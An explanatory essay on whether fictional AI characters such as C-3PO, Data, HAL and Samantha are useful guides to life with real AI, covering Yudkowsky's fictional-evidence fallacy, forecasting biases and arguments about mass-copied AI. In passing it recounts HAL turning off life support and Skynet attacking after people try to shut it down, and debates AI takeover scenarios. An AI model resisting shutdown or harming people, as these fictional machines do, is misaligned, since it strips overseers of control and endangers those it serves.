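# Science fiction as a guide to everyday life with advanced AI

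## Fictional AI assistants and what they are asked to predict

A fictional assistant is a machine character, or a ship's computer, that understands ordinary speech and helps people. Writers imagined such machines long before engineers could build anything like them. A 2025 article on the electronics site Hackaday cites Eando Binder's story "I, Robot" (1939), whose robot speaks fluently, and, as a less certain example, E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which it is unclear whether the Machine talks. In 1939, Bell Labs' electronic speech synthesizer still needed a human operator, and the lab did not demonstrate a machine that could recognize spoken digits until 1952.

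Audiences knew talking computers from stories for decades before they could buy one, and many people still use those stories to picture daily life with advanced AI. In *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, Stone (2025) asked whether chatbots such as ChatGPT might be heading toward Data, C-3PO or the Terminator. How useful these characters are as a guide depends first on what they do in their stories.

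### Seven fictional assistants

The computer of the starship *Enterprise* in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994) responds to speech anywhere on board. It looks up records, reports on the ship's systems and makes food and drink to order. *Tea, Earl Grey, Hot* (Axtell and Munteanu, 2021) compared the crew's exchanges with the computer to people's exchanges with present-day voice assistants. The crew's exchanges were brief and functional, relied heavily on context, mixed speech with other kinds of input, and often ended without a spoken answer from the computer.

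The Star Trek computer is also implausibly quick. Andrew Dana Hudson, a science fiction writer, collected examples in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Make It So* (2022). In *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, a commander asks his doctor to check the enrollment records of every music academy on a planet during one man's lifetime, and the doctor finishes in barely a second, faster than anyone could type the search. Hudson supposes that the computer overhears the order and prepares the command, so the officer only has to confirm it. He admits that this is a viewer's invention, since the editors simply cut the waiting. Yet when someone requests a glass of water, the same computer asks for the temperature instead of predicting it.

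C-3PO, the gold humanoid robot of the *Star Wars* films (from 1977), is a "protocol droid", a machine for etiquette and translation. His official biography, *C-3PO (See-Threepio)*, credits him with more than seven million forms of communication. A nine-year-old slave boy built him from junkyard scrap to help the boy's mother around the house. He serves his later owners much like an anxious butler, interpreting, quoting the odds, worrying aloud and getting on Han Solo's nerves.

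Data is an android, a robot in human form, who serves as second officer on the *Enterprise*. He calculates far faster than his colleagues, lacks emotions for most of his story and would like to be more human. He operates a console by hand, like the rest of the bridge crew. In the episode "The Measure of a Man" (1989), a court has to decide whether he may refuse to let a scientist take him apart to build more androids like him.

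HAL 9000 runs the spacecraft in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and chats with the astronauts. They treat him as a colleague until he stops cooperating and turns off life support. JARVIS, in the *Iron Man* films (from 2008), runs Tony Stark's house and workshop and helps him fly his armored suit. Hudson half-jokes that Iron Man is really JARVIS "with a little strategic input from Tony."

In *Her* (2013), Samantha is a commercial operating system with a woman's voice. Theodore, a lonely man whose job is writing other people's personal letters, installs her to get organized and falls in love with her. Late in the film, he learns that she is talking with 8,316 others at the same time and is in love with 641 of them.

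The best-known literary example is the Young Lady's Illustrated Primer, an interactive schoolbook that a poor girl acquires and grows up with in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age* (1995). Andres Guadamuz, on his blog TechnoLlama in July 2026, counts the Primer among the few accurate portraits of AI in fiction because it teaches through conversation, adapts to the learner, makes up stories on demand, and walks her through the reasoning instead of giving her the answer. However, the Primer needs a human actor to speak its lines.

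### Forecast, illustration, goal

People use these stories in three ways. One is as a forecast, which gives a rough idea of what machines will do and how people will live with them. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does this in passing when it compares future AI systems to C-3PO or Data. A forecast can turn out wrong, and anyone can check it against the machines that exist.

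A story used as an illustration does not run that risk. "The Measure of a Man" explores what would make a machine a person, and it would work equally well if nobody ever built an android. Lecturers in computer ethics at the University of Kentucky have taught from it. Guadamuz, on TechnoLlama, also treats the droids of *Star Wars* as an illustration, reading them as property and slaves, and he holds that much science fiction is about the present and does not try to predict. That may excuse the writers, but it does not help a viewer who took their depiction of AI as a forecast and planned around it.

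Designers use fictional assistants as goals for real products. In a talk presented as Google Design's *Design Is [Helpful]*, Nandini Stocker of Google treats the Star Trek computer, JARVIS and Samantha as the still unfulfilled promise of speech technology, and examines what is slowing progress. Nathan Shedroff and Christopher Noessel wrote a book of design lessons from science fiction, and UX Magazine's *Make It So* printed some of its passages on Star Trek. Amazon said its aim for the voice assistant Alexa was the Star Trek computer. In the University of Toronto's *Tea, Earl Grey, hot!* (2021), Benett Axtell said that people often present Alexa as the ideal of speech interaction. She found existing products too narrow a standard, so she turned to Star Trek to see what users were not getting.

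This last use makes the forecasts harder to test. If a company sells a talking speaker because its engineers grew up on Star Trek and liked the ship's talking computer, the product will match the show, but that is poor evidence that the scriptwriters foresaw where technology was going. The voice may not even have been a prediction. One reader commented under the Hackaday article that computers on screen have voice interfaces because "watching people type is boring."

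Designers can copy an assistant's voice or manner from a story, but they don't decide how the machine will affect employment or how many rival firms will sell one like it. A story that predicted those outcomes correctly would deserve more credit as a forecast than one that got the voice right.

### Six comparison questions

Calling a chatbot "like C-3PO" lumps together several kinds of similarity. Six questions can separate them, and the same questions apply to both fictional characters and real products.

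| Question | C-3PO | The Star Trek computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Interface:** how do people and the machine communicate? | Ordinary conversation, face to face with a humanoid body | Short spoken orders and touch panels, often with no spoken reply |
| **Abilities:** what can it do, and where does it fail? | Translates, advises on etiquette, quotes odds; panics easily | Searches records, monitors and runs ship's systems, makes food; can be obtuse about simple requests |
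| **Number of copies:** how many are there, and can someone make more? | One individual, though other protocol droids exist; a backup of his memory serves only to restore him | In effect one per ship, serving everyone aboard at once |
| **Ownership and price:** who owns it, and who pays? | Private property; scavengers sell him to a farmer, and Luke Skywalker later offers him to a gangster as a gift | Starfleet, the service that runs the ship; the crew pay nothing to use it |
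| **Relation to the user:** servant, colleague, friend or equipment? | Servant and companion, whose masters can order his memory wiped | Equipment that the crew command and rarely discuss |
| **Effect on society:** what changes because it exists? | Little that the films show; people still farm, trade, smuggle and fly | Fast research and easy meals; people still staff the bridge, engineering and sickbay |

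The row on copies shows a difference between these characters and ordinary software. In one of the later films, C-3PO agrees to a memory wipe so that his friends can read a forbidden inscription, and R2-D2 afterwards restores him from a backup. His friends could have loaded that backup into a second body and had two of him, but nobody proposes it. In "The Measure of a Man", a friend warns Captain Picard that a whole supply of Datas at Starfleet's disposal would amount to slavery, and the court lets Data refuse, which keeps him rare. A firm that owns a program faces no such obstacle, and it pays only for the hardware and power to run a second copy.

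### Language models, agents and AGI

Most of the products that people now compare with these characters use a language model, which is a neural network that has learned to continue text. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, the network receives a passage of human writing and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The training software then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the network would give the actual continuation a higher probability next time. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. To write something, the finished model produces a likely next word, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the process with the longer text.

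A network with only this training might follow a question with five more questions, as an exam paper does. Developers therefore train it further, typically on example conversations and on people's judgments of which replies are better, until it answers requests. Stone notes that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language adds to the impression of a person on the other side.

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a web search or a command line. The model writes a request for a tool, other software runs it and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there, sometimes with another request. According to one commenter under the Hackaday article, a model with access to a Linux command line can check the USB ports, write a small program, download a compiler, load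 the program onto a circuit board, and then find a sound file to give itself a round of applause. The search through the music academies in *Deep Space Nine* is also a task for an agent, because it involves finding the right archives, working out the dates and filtering the names, whereas asking the ship's computer for a definition needs only a single reply.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI that can do most of the mental work a person can do. Stone defines it more loosely, as machines with human-like intelligence. Data, HAL and Samantha easily meet the stricter definition. The *Enterprise* computer is hard to classify because it obeys orders and answers questions but seldom acts unasked. Real systems may be even harder to classify. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field at the University of Montreal, told Stone that there might never be a moment when AI crosses the AGI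 threshold, because its abilities develop so unevenly. Data's abilities are also uneven, but an audience can learn in one episode that he is superb at arithmetic and poor at jokes.

### Too capable and too tame

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, argues in Stone's article that today's tools share little more than a name with the thinking, feeling machines of science fiction. "There's no 'I' inside of this," she says, and Stone reports that experts overwhelmingly agree such tools are not sentient. On this view, someone who expects Samantha will wrongly believe that these tools have minds.

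A more ordinary version of the same complaint is about reliability. The Hackaday writer says the same sentence to Google's voice assistant every night to start a playlist. It works about seven times in ten. Two times in ten he gets children's lullabies or something stranger, and occasionally he gets an error message. The *Enterprise* computer also malfunctions, but generally to serve that week's plot.

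Guadamuz makes the opposite complaint on TechnoLlama, in response to a post by Andrew Curran asking why AI in fiction so often lacks abilities that real AI already has. Guadamuz finds most fictional AI dumber and less useful than any of the leading AI models of 2026. He attributes this partly to failures of imagination and to the computers that authors knew, but his main explanation is plot. A computer that could work through every scenario in a battle would end the story before the heroes had done anything, and fantasy writers limit magic for the same reason. The onboard computers in *Project Hail Mary* are dim so that the stranded scientist can look clever. Frank Herbert avoided the problem in *Dune* by having humanity outlaw thinking machines. Guadamuz thinks even the nearly all-powerful Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels talk like people.

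Much of this dispute arises because the critics are asking different questions. Bender is mainly asking what kind of thing the user is dealing with, while Guadamuz is asking what it can do. Both can be right about Data, who has more of a self than any chatbot has been shown to have but may be less capable as an all-purpose helper. The disagreement about abilities is harder to settle, partly because the critics were judging different machines. The Hackaday writer was addressing a household voice assistant in early 2025, while Guadamuz had in mind the best language models of mid-2026. The Hackaday writer's view is also mixed. Despite the lullabies, he thinks computers can now produce and understand speech better than most fiction anticipated.

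## When an invented story counts as evidence

Bender and Guadamuz compare fictional machines with real ones and report the differences, which doesn't require treating the fiction as evidence about real machines. Someone who expects an advanced household AI to behave like Data is treating it as evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, has long argued that this is a mistake. He first called it "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461. The entry defines it as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that somebody invented and selected to write fiction.

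### From a film to an expectation

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, begins by noting that storytellers choose events that will hold an audience. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and with no successor. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots, but not much fun to watch. A careful viewer could try to correct for this selection by mentally removing the heroics.

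Yudkowsky thinks such corrections fall short, because an author also has to invent an answer to every question the story raises. A forecaster can spread probability over several outcomes or admit ignorance, but a novelist has to pick one outcome. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero boards an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. The makers of *Her* had to give Samantha some voice, some sense of humor and some number of other users, whether or not they had any opinion about real products. Viewers can't tell from the film which of these choices were guesses about the future and which only filled a gap.

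The rest of the argument concerns the audience. Yudkowsky's draft book chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) describes the fallacy as a mix of two errors that psychologists had already studied, anchoring and availability.

Anchoring is the habit of starting an estimate from whatever figure or picture is at hand and then adjusting it too little. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the gap. In a later experiment, absurd dates for Einstein's first visit to the United States, such as 1215, shifted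 estimates as much as plausible ones did.

Someone who starts from C-3PO and adjusts will soon drop the gold plating and the anxious manner, but may well still imagine one machine with one body, one character and one owner. It is less certain that films influence people the way the wheel did in the anchoring experiments. Yudkowsky reasons that if a briefly presented number has this much effect, a whole book or television show should have more, but he is extrapolating from experiments that did not test science fiction.

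Availability is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people wrongly guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because words beginning with R are easier to recall. The same habit distorts estimates of danger. People in one study mistakenly rated homicide a more frequent cause of death than diabetes, and in a follow-up, errors of this kind correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with selective reporting in two newspapers. The newspapers reported real deaths, but for much of the twentieth century, anyone trying to think of a machine that could hold a conversation had only invented examples to draw on.

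Yudkowsky thinks audiences treat the *Terminator* films as a case from history, something that happened once on another planet and might happen here. He doesn't claim that they believe the story. Viewers did not hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997, the date of its nuclear war. He caught himself making the same mistake in an argument about brain implants. Somebody pointed out that the most technologically advanced character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* didn't seem very powerful, and Yudkowsky protested that the man had lost most of his hardware. Then he realized that the hardware had never existed. He could properly say only that Vinge chose to write the character that way, for reasons that might or might not include an honest forecast.

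Detail causes a separate problem. Each detail an author adds to a scenario can lower its probability but never raise it, because two things can't happen together more often than either one happens. People often judge the more detailed scenario to be more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. At a congress of professional forecasters, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to rate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group rated the probability of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher figures. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, so the longer story felt more likely.

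A writer for The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on a talk that Yudkowsky gave that year, called the conjunction fallacy a ridiculous example, because "plausible does not mean probable." This is a fair point about everyday speech, in which a plausible story is a coherent one, but it doesn't explain why people also committed the fallacy when money was at stake. Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students $25 if a sequence of their choice turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which could win only if the shorter one won too. Yet 65% of the students bet on the longer sequence, apparently because its higher share of green made it look more typical of the die.

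Films are full of details, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. If seven features of Samantha, the AI in *Her*, each had an independent 90% chance of turning out right, the chance of getting all seven right would be about 48%, though people tend to guess higher.

Yudkowsky also tries to measure how much evidence a person skips by starting from a film. He treats the world of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a "100-bit proposition", meaning one so specific that its odds before any evidence are about 1 to 2^100. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds. After 98 bits they stand at 1 to 4, and seven more bits make them 32 to 1 in favor. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to justify considering the scenario, and someone who opens a conversation with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step.

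Adding a second film doesn't help much. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy. A similar question about home life would be whether a household assistant will be more like C-3PO or Samantha. Both have a single personality that persists from day to day, so people who start with them may never consider a machine without one.

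### What a plot needs from its machines

Bostrom's remark about extinction films concerns disasters. Guadamuz gives a more useful account of selection for helpful machines, writing on TechnoLlama that a capable enough computer "would solve the plot" unless the author makes it dim or bans it. *Dune* has such a ban, and in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, ancient prohibitions have left almost no robots in the galaxy. The commander in *Battlestar Galactica* refuses to have networked computers on his ship. In *Star Wars*, Obi-Wan tells Luke to turn off his targeting computer and trust the Force.

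An author can also make the machine more or less human. Guadamuz observes that Data is never advanced enough to break the story, and that his wish to be human wins the audience's sympathy, much as Pinocchio's does. Evil machines are useful to a story too. HAL goes mad because of his orders. Skynet, the military system in the *Terminator* films, launches its missiles after people panic and try to shut it down. In both cases the makers are at fault, which Guadamuz finds an unsatisfying account of how an AI might go wrong. The deeper obstacle for Vinge was that authors can't convincingly portray minds far greater than their own. But authors also face pressure to fit machines to the plot, even machines they understand perfectly well.

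These are one reader's interpretations, and it is easy to find a plot-based reason for almost anything afterward. Guadamuz himself attributes the limits of the war-planning computer in *WarGames* (1983) partly to the limits of computers at the time. Its writers were working from evidence that is now out of date. Some authors also portray AI in ways the plot doesn't require. In Vinge's *Rainbows End*, the AIs are mostly expert assistants, embedded everywhere, that help people research, translate and organize information. Guadamuz counts them among the really good portrayals.

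### Film conventions in predictions of catastrophe

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks storytelling habits shape films and also serious predictions that AI will wipe out humanity. He made this case in 2024 in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published in Understanding AI. His example is *The Imitation Game*, a film about Alan Turing and the breaking of the German Enigma codes in the Second World War.

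At the film's turning point, Turing has an idea in a bar, runs back to his machine and breaks the code in minutes, whereas the real codebreakers spent months refining their methods. Lee sees the same plot device in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI becomes able to improve its own design and may far surpass human ability within days or even minutes. He replies that companies already use language models to build the next ones, a little more each time. By his count, Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models describes more than 30 uses of earlier Llama models to filter or produce training data, and it credits or thanks 736 people.

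Films also often feature a lone hero. *The Imitation Game* gives Turing a team of about six, when thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park. Bostrom's counterpart is the "singleton", one AI that gains control of the whole world. Lee instead expects many people to have copies of advanced AI, and compares the result to a chess match in which the human player also has a chess program. He traces a third assumption, that advanced AI will have human traits such as greed and ambition, to characters like C-3PO and HAL. His counterexample is the software that drives Waymo's robot taxis, which has no real personality and starts afresh after every ride. The last trope is the misunderstood genius, whose ideas are too deep for anyone to check. The real Turing had to explain his machine to his superiors and make it simple enough for hundreds of women to operate.

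Some of Lee's argument is out of date. He relied on ChatGPT forgetting each conversation before the next, and he doubted that anyone would want AI systems with broad freedom to act. Agents now work through long tasks with little supervision, though that doesn't give them C-3PO's character. A reader also commented that Lee had attacked weak versions of the opposing argument, since firms that remove people from decisions may outcompete firms that don't. A scenario's resemblance to a film can't settle that dispute. It gives a reason to suspect that a forecaster chose the scenario because it was easy to imagine, but it doesn't answer the forecaster's arguments.

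### How far one story should move an estimate

Yudkowsky's complaint about Vinge's character did not rule out giving the author's choice some weight, provided it was the right amount. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, provides a way to calculate that amount. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

An invented story is weak evidence for a claim if writers would be almost as likely to tell it if the claim were false. For example, suppose a reader who hasn't yet seen any films thinks there is a 30% chance that household AI will mostly have one lasting personality, like C-3PO, rather than a set of characters that users pick and discard. Suppose also that 85% of writers would give their fictional assistant a single personality if the claim is true, and 80% would if it is false, because drama needs characters. In 1,000 possible futures with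 one writer each, the claim is true in 300, and 255 of those writers produce an assistant with a single personality. It is false in the other 700, where 560 writers do the same. The claim is therefore true in 255 of the 815 futures with such a story, or 31%, so reading one should raise the reader's estimate by only about one percentage point.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two percentages, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Here it is 85 to 80, or about 1.06. The closer the two percentages are, the weaker the evidence from the story. If writers would invent a personality equally often in either kind of future, the estimate would not change at all. There are grounds for thinking the percentages are very close. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, calls the idea of AI as a "they" an anthropomorphic conceit that Hollywood has fed.

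The result changes if the author worked the feature out from physics or economics, such as what it would cost a company to maintain a separate character for every user. Suppose 60% of such authors would choose a single personality if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the author would then choose a single personality in 180 where the claim is true and 140 where it is false, so the estimate rises from 30% to 56%.

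Ten independent stories, each with a ratio of 1.06, would together raise the estimate to 44%. But screenwriters grow up on one another's films, and if nine of the ten stories simply copied the tenth, the estimate would be only 31%. A story is stronger evidence when it departs from what makes good drama. If a writer left the assistant without a fixed personality, even though giving it one would be more dramatic, the estimate would fall to 24%.

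It can be hard to tell which details run counter to what the story requires. Samantha's 8,316 simultaneous conversations in *Her* look like a sober inference about what software can do, but the plot also depends on them to break Theodore's heart.

### Wells and the atomic bomb

The standard case of real foresight in fiction is *The World Set Free*, which H. G. Wells wrote in 1913 and published the next year. In the novel, people use atomic energy for industry, then build atomic bombs and destroy the world's major cities in a war set in 1956. Wells had been following the science. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, an article on the history of the chain reaction, quotes a passage in which he names Ramsay, Rutherford and Soddy as scientists already raising the problem of releasing atomic energy, and notes that he dated its solution as early as 1933. He also got a good deal wrong.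 His bombs burn for days instead of exploding all at once, and his war ends in a world government.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* in Berlin in 1932. He recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that it made a great impression on him, but that he took it for fiction and didn't ask whether such things could happen. In September 1933, newspapers quoted Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, as calling talk of atomic energy on an industrial scale moonshine. Szilard was thinking about this on a walk through London when a mechanism occurred to him. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each could set off another atom, and a large enough mass would keep the reaction going. He didn't know which element would do it, and his first candidate, beryllium, was wrong, but he applied for a patent in the spring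 of 1934. He later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he had read Wells and knew what a chain reaction would mean.

Wells, the novelist, predicted better than the eminent physicist whether anyone could release atomic energy, as one might expect of an author whose likelihood ratio was well above 1. But Szilard concluded that a bomb was possible from the physics of neutrons, not from Wells. The novel gave him a picture of the consequences, which made him careful with the patent. One famous success also doesn't show how often writers predict correctly. Measuring that requires a scored list of their predictions, including the failures.

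Wells's atomic bombs are also a reason not to dismiss an idea because it sounds like science fiction. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, imagines a President Roosevelt who dismissed Einstein and Szilard's 1939 letter about atomic bombs because he had already come across them in Wells's novel. The real Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. On this view, science fiction authors are neither prophets nor "anti-prophets" who are bound to be wrong. Lee disagrees with Yudkowsky about catastrophe but also calls this kind of dismissal silly, because self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago.

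### Stories that are not forecasts

In her introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, a novel whose characters are androgynous, Ursula K. Le Guin wrote that science fiction "is not predictive; it is descriptive." She said she was observing that people already are androgynous, at odd times of day and in certain weathers, not predicting that everyone would be in a thousand years. She called the method a thought experiment, in which the writer supposes that something is so and sees what happens. She found strict extrapolation crude and compared it to feeding mice huge doses of a food additive to learn what small doses do to people, which almost inevitably results in cancer.

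Le Guin, writing as a novelist, also described the effect that worries Yudkowsky. Novelists surround their inventions with real prisons, battles and laboratory techniques, and these checkable facts make readers forget that the rest never happened.

The Canadian novelist Robert J. Sawyer sees the job differently. In a conference keynote that McMaster University keeps under the title *Looking Forward* (2013), he said that science fiction is the only area of fiction that routinely extrapolates from known information. Le Guin granted that extrapolation is an element of the genre, and she and Sawyer may each be right about their own books. A reader who wants a forecast therefore has to find out how a particular author worked.

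In scenario work, planners invent several futures to test a present decision, and the value of those futures doesn't depend on how likely they are. Mechanical Dolphin's *It's not about tomorrow, 1* (2021), a blog post that takes Le Guin as its starting point, recommends choosing futures for how usefully they challenge people's understanding of the present. *Her* can serve this purpose. At the end of the film, all the operating systems leave, and Theodore has no say in it. A family deciding whether to let a lonely grandfather rely on a companion chatbot can ask what he would do if the company withdrew it, which is worth asking whether the chance is 2% or 40%.

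Yudkowsky's objection applies if *Her* is the only future the family considers. He thought the worst effect of borrowed stories was that people stop using their own imaginations. This family would prepare for heartbreak, but it would also need to consider a future that is unlikely to be filmed, in which the chatbot stays, the grandfather depends on it, and the company triples the subscription price.

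## The argument that fiction understates disruption

Many films about talking machines imagine very capable AI but leave jobs, institutions and daily routines much as they were. The example of the family with the companion chatbot does the same, since a company still sells subscriptions and somebody in the house still has a job that pays for one. Several writers on AI think this unchanged-society assumption makes science fiction greatly understate how much AI would change everyday life.

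### A normal world with C-3PO in it

The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* responds to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose normal technology view holds that AI will change society over decades, through slow adoption, as electricity and the internet did. In an interview, Narayanan described a future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI. The poster imagined the machines as C-3PO or Data, about as safe as people, and set aside all the dangers of superintelligence, but still could not see what would be normal about such a world.

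Work is part of the difficulty. The machines of the Industrial Revolution mostly took over manual labor and simple, repetitive tasks, and people moved into jobs that needed more thought. The poster asks what would be left for people to do if machines took over the thinking as well.

The other part is the standing of the machines. According to functionalism, something is a mind because of how it works, regardless of what it is made of. In a 2020 survey, 33% of English-speaking philosophers accepted or leaned toward this view. A functionalist would find it hard to deny that a system able to run Apple in place of Tim Cook was conscious. At the very least, the poster expects a major public argument over whether to keep such systems as unpaid workers or give them legal rights. The *Star Wars* films are full of machines in this position, but the characters hardly ever discuss the question.

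One commenter agreed that "normal" was a misleading word but doubted that Narayanan's future needed anything like C-3PO, because an executive could defer to many separate systems, each competent at one narrow job. The commenter conceded that Narayanan does expect general systems eventually, though later than many people think and after long use of lesser ones. Narayanan said that a fairly general personal assistant working out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment.

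By the end of the exchange, the poster was less sure what Narayanan had meant, and remarked that people "just imagine completely different things based on the same descriptions." This can happen even when the description names a film character. Readers who picture C-3PO know how the machine talks, but not how many there are or what one costs to run.

### The argument in steps

The poster imagined capable machines without asking how many there would be. With that question added, the complaint about fiction becomes an argument that a reader can check one premise at a time:

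1. A machine with the abilities of Data or C-3PO runs on software, so its owner could copy it, run it day and night, speed it up and set it to research.
2. If owners could do this, many of them would.
3. A society in which they did would not keep the jobs, institutions and routines it had before.
4. Many stories include such a machine and leave those things much as they were.
5. Those stories are therefore inconsistent.

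The conclusion is about stories, so it would hold even if nobody ever built an android. A story can avoid it by explaining why its machines haven't changed society more. In *The Next Generation*, nobody in Starfleet knows how to build another Data, and in *Dune*, thinking machines are banned. Neither explanation works for *Star Wars*, in which a nine-year-old builds C-3PO from scrap.

People tend to skip the second premise. Even if an owner could run a million copies, the law might not allow it, and customers might not pay for what the copies produced. Most of the serious disagreement is about this step and the next.

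### Ten thousand copies

Once a program exists, another working copy costs only the hardware and power to run it. Suppose a firm owns a program that does an office job as well as a person does, and runs 10,000 copies for all 168 hours of the week. Together the copies work 1.68 million hours, as many as 42,000 people on 40-hour weeks. If each copy also works ten times as fast as a person, they do the work of 420,000 people.

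The sum counts hours of mental work and leaves out nearly everything else, including the chips and electricity each copy needs. In *Taking AGI Literally*, an unfinished draft, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) imagines 100 million AI workers, each equivalent to a person, because roughly that many chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 may exist in 2030. At one chip per worker, the firm's 10,000 copies would occupy one ten-thousandth of the world's supply. The extra speed may require more chips, though. If running a copy ten times as fast takes ten times the chips, the firm gains nothing it couldn't have had by running more copies.

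Copying a program also doesn't give the copy a body. Somebody has to manufacture one for each extra C-3PO, and a program that designs drugs still has to wait for the cells in the dish to grow. A court or a hospital may also require a human to sign the document. Demand is limited too, since a town needs far fewer than 420,000 protocol droids for advice on etiquette.

The novelist Vernor Vinge pointed out that speed alone can only improve a mind so much. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. Similarly, a faster C-3PO would translate more pages per hour but would not become a physicist.

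Accounting for these omissions could make the figure much smaller, but it would still not match the films, where a household has one machine and no neighbor considers getting a thousand.

### The army of Datas

*Star Trek* raised the prospect of androids in large numbers in "The Measure of a Man," when Guinan, the ship's bartender, warns her friend Captain Picard by asking him to consider "an army of Datas, all disposable." After the trial, the series largely drops the question, and the *Enterprise* goes on with its human crew and one android.

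The writers returned to the idea in later episodes, according to Den of Geek's article on *Star Trek*'s machine workers. About a year after the trial, Data builds a daughter, and Starfleet tries to take her away. Later, he risks his career to stop a mining project from sacrificing small repair robots that have learned to protect themselves. In *Star Trek: Voyager*, copies of a holographic doctor dig ore on an asteroid. In *Star Trek: Picard*, androids at a plant on Mars work without reward until they revolt, and the Federation bans artificial life.

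All these stories are about whether anyone may own such beings. Hardly any cover how the beings would affect wages, research or the number of human officers a ship needs. The asteroid mine is the oddest case, because a society that can duplicate a physician at will uses the duplicates to mine with pickaxes.

Den of Geek also recalls an episode in which the ship's engineer asks the computer for a detective-story opponent who can beat Data, and the computer creates a conscious one. If it can produce a mind to rival Data's on request, it is hard to see why the crew would ever again need to solve an engineering problem themselves. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a gwern.net essay about human cloning in fiction, complains in passing that science fiction makes "bizarrely weak, inept use" of copied AIs.

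Manu Saadia, who wrote a book on the economics of *Star Trek*, would disagree that the franchise leaves society unchanged. In *Star Trek Knew 50 Years Ago That Robots Would Take All of Our Jobs*, Saadia (2016) points out that the Federation has eliminated poverty and nobody there has to work. This is because of the replicator, a machine that makes food or tools on request, which the Federation provides free to everyone. Saadia stresses that this is a political decision, since some alien societies in the show charge for the same service.

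He is right about money and the duty to work, so the criticism that society stays unchanged fits *Star Wars* much better than *Star Trek*. But the upheaval in *Star Trek* comes from the replicator, a machine that makes things. Artificial intelligence changes much less, and people still do the research, command the ships and even, as Den of Geek notes, peel potatoes in restaurants.

### Vinge's wall

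Vinge, a science fiction writer himself, explained why writers stop short. He told a NASA symposium in 1993 that authors who tried to extrapolate technology seriously had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future." He reasoned that once machines exceed human intelligence, they will drive progress, including the design of still more intelligent machines, in ways a human author can't follow. Writers could once set such developments millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now showed the future becoming unknowable soon.

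In notes added in 2003, Vinge wrote that space adventures could be sorted by how their authors handled this problem. He admitted that he and his colleagues had "a bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible or keeping them away from the plot. An author who uses such a trick would leave society recognizable whether or not he expected it to stay that way. By the likelihood-ratio reasoning in the previous section, a calm story is therefore very weak evidence of a calm future.

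Vinge's argument, however, concerns machines more capable than Data. He considered superhuman ability the essence of the change, and wrote that without it people would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed." The Star Wars galaxy, where droids like C-3PO are common but seem to have changed little, might be an example. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and ten years later he still thought that range reasonable.

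The objection he took most seriously is to the first premise. Engineers might have all the hardware they need and still be unable to organize it into a mind, because large software projects become too complex. He offered a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold increase in power adds the same amount. Engineers in that world might never learn to "teach" a machine instead of programming it. The objection has less force now that developers train language models on text rather than programming their abilities by hand.

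### Copying as an engine of growth

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy, makes an argument that doesn't depend on superhuman minds. In *The Duplicator* (2021), he says that the futures in science fiction films differ from the present mainly in their buildings, gadgets, robots, medicine and vehicles, while the people have the same goals and worries as today. He thinks the world could change more before 2100 than it has in *Star Trek* by the time Captain Kirk takes command, about a century and a half later.

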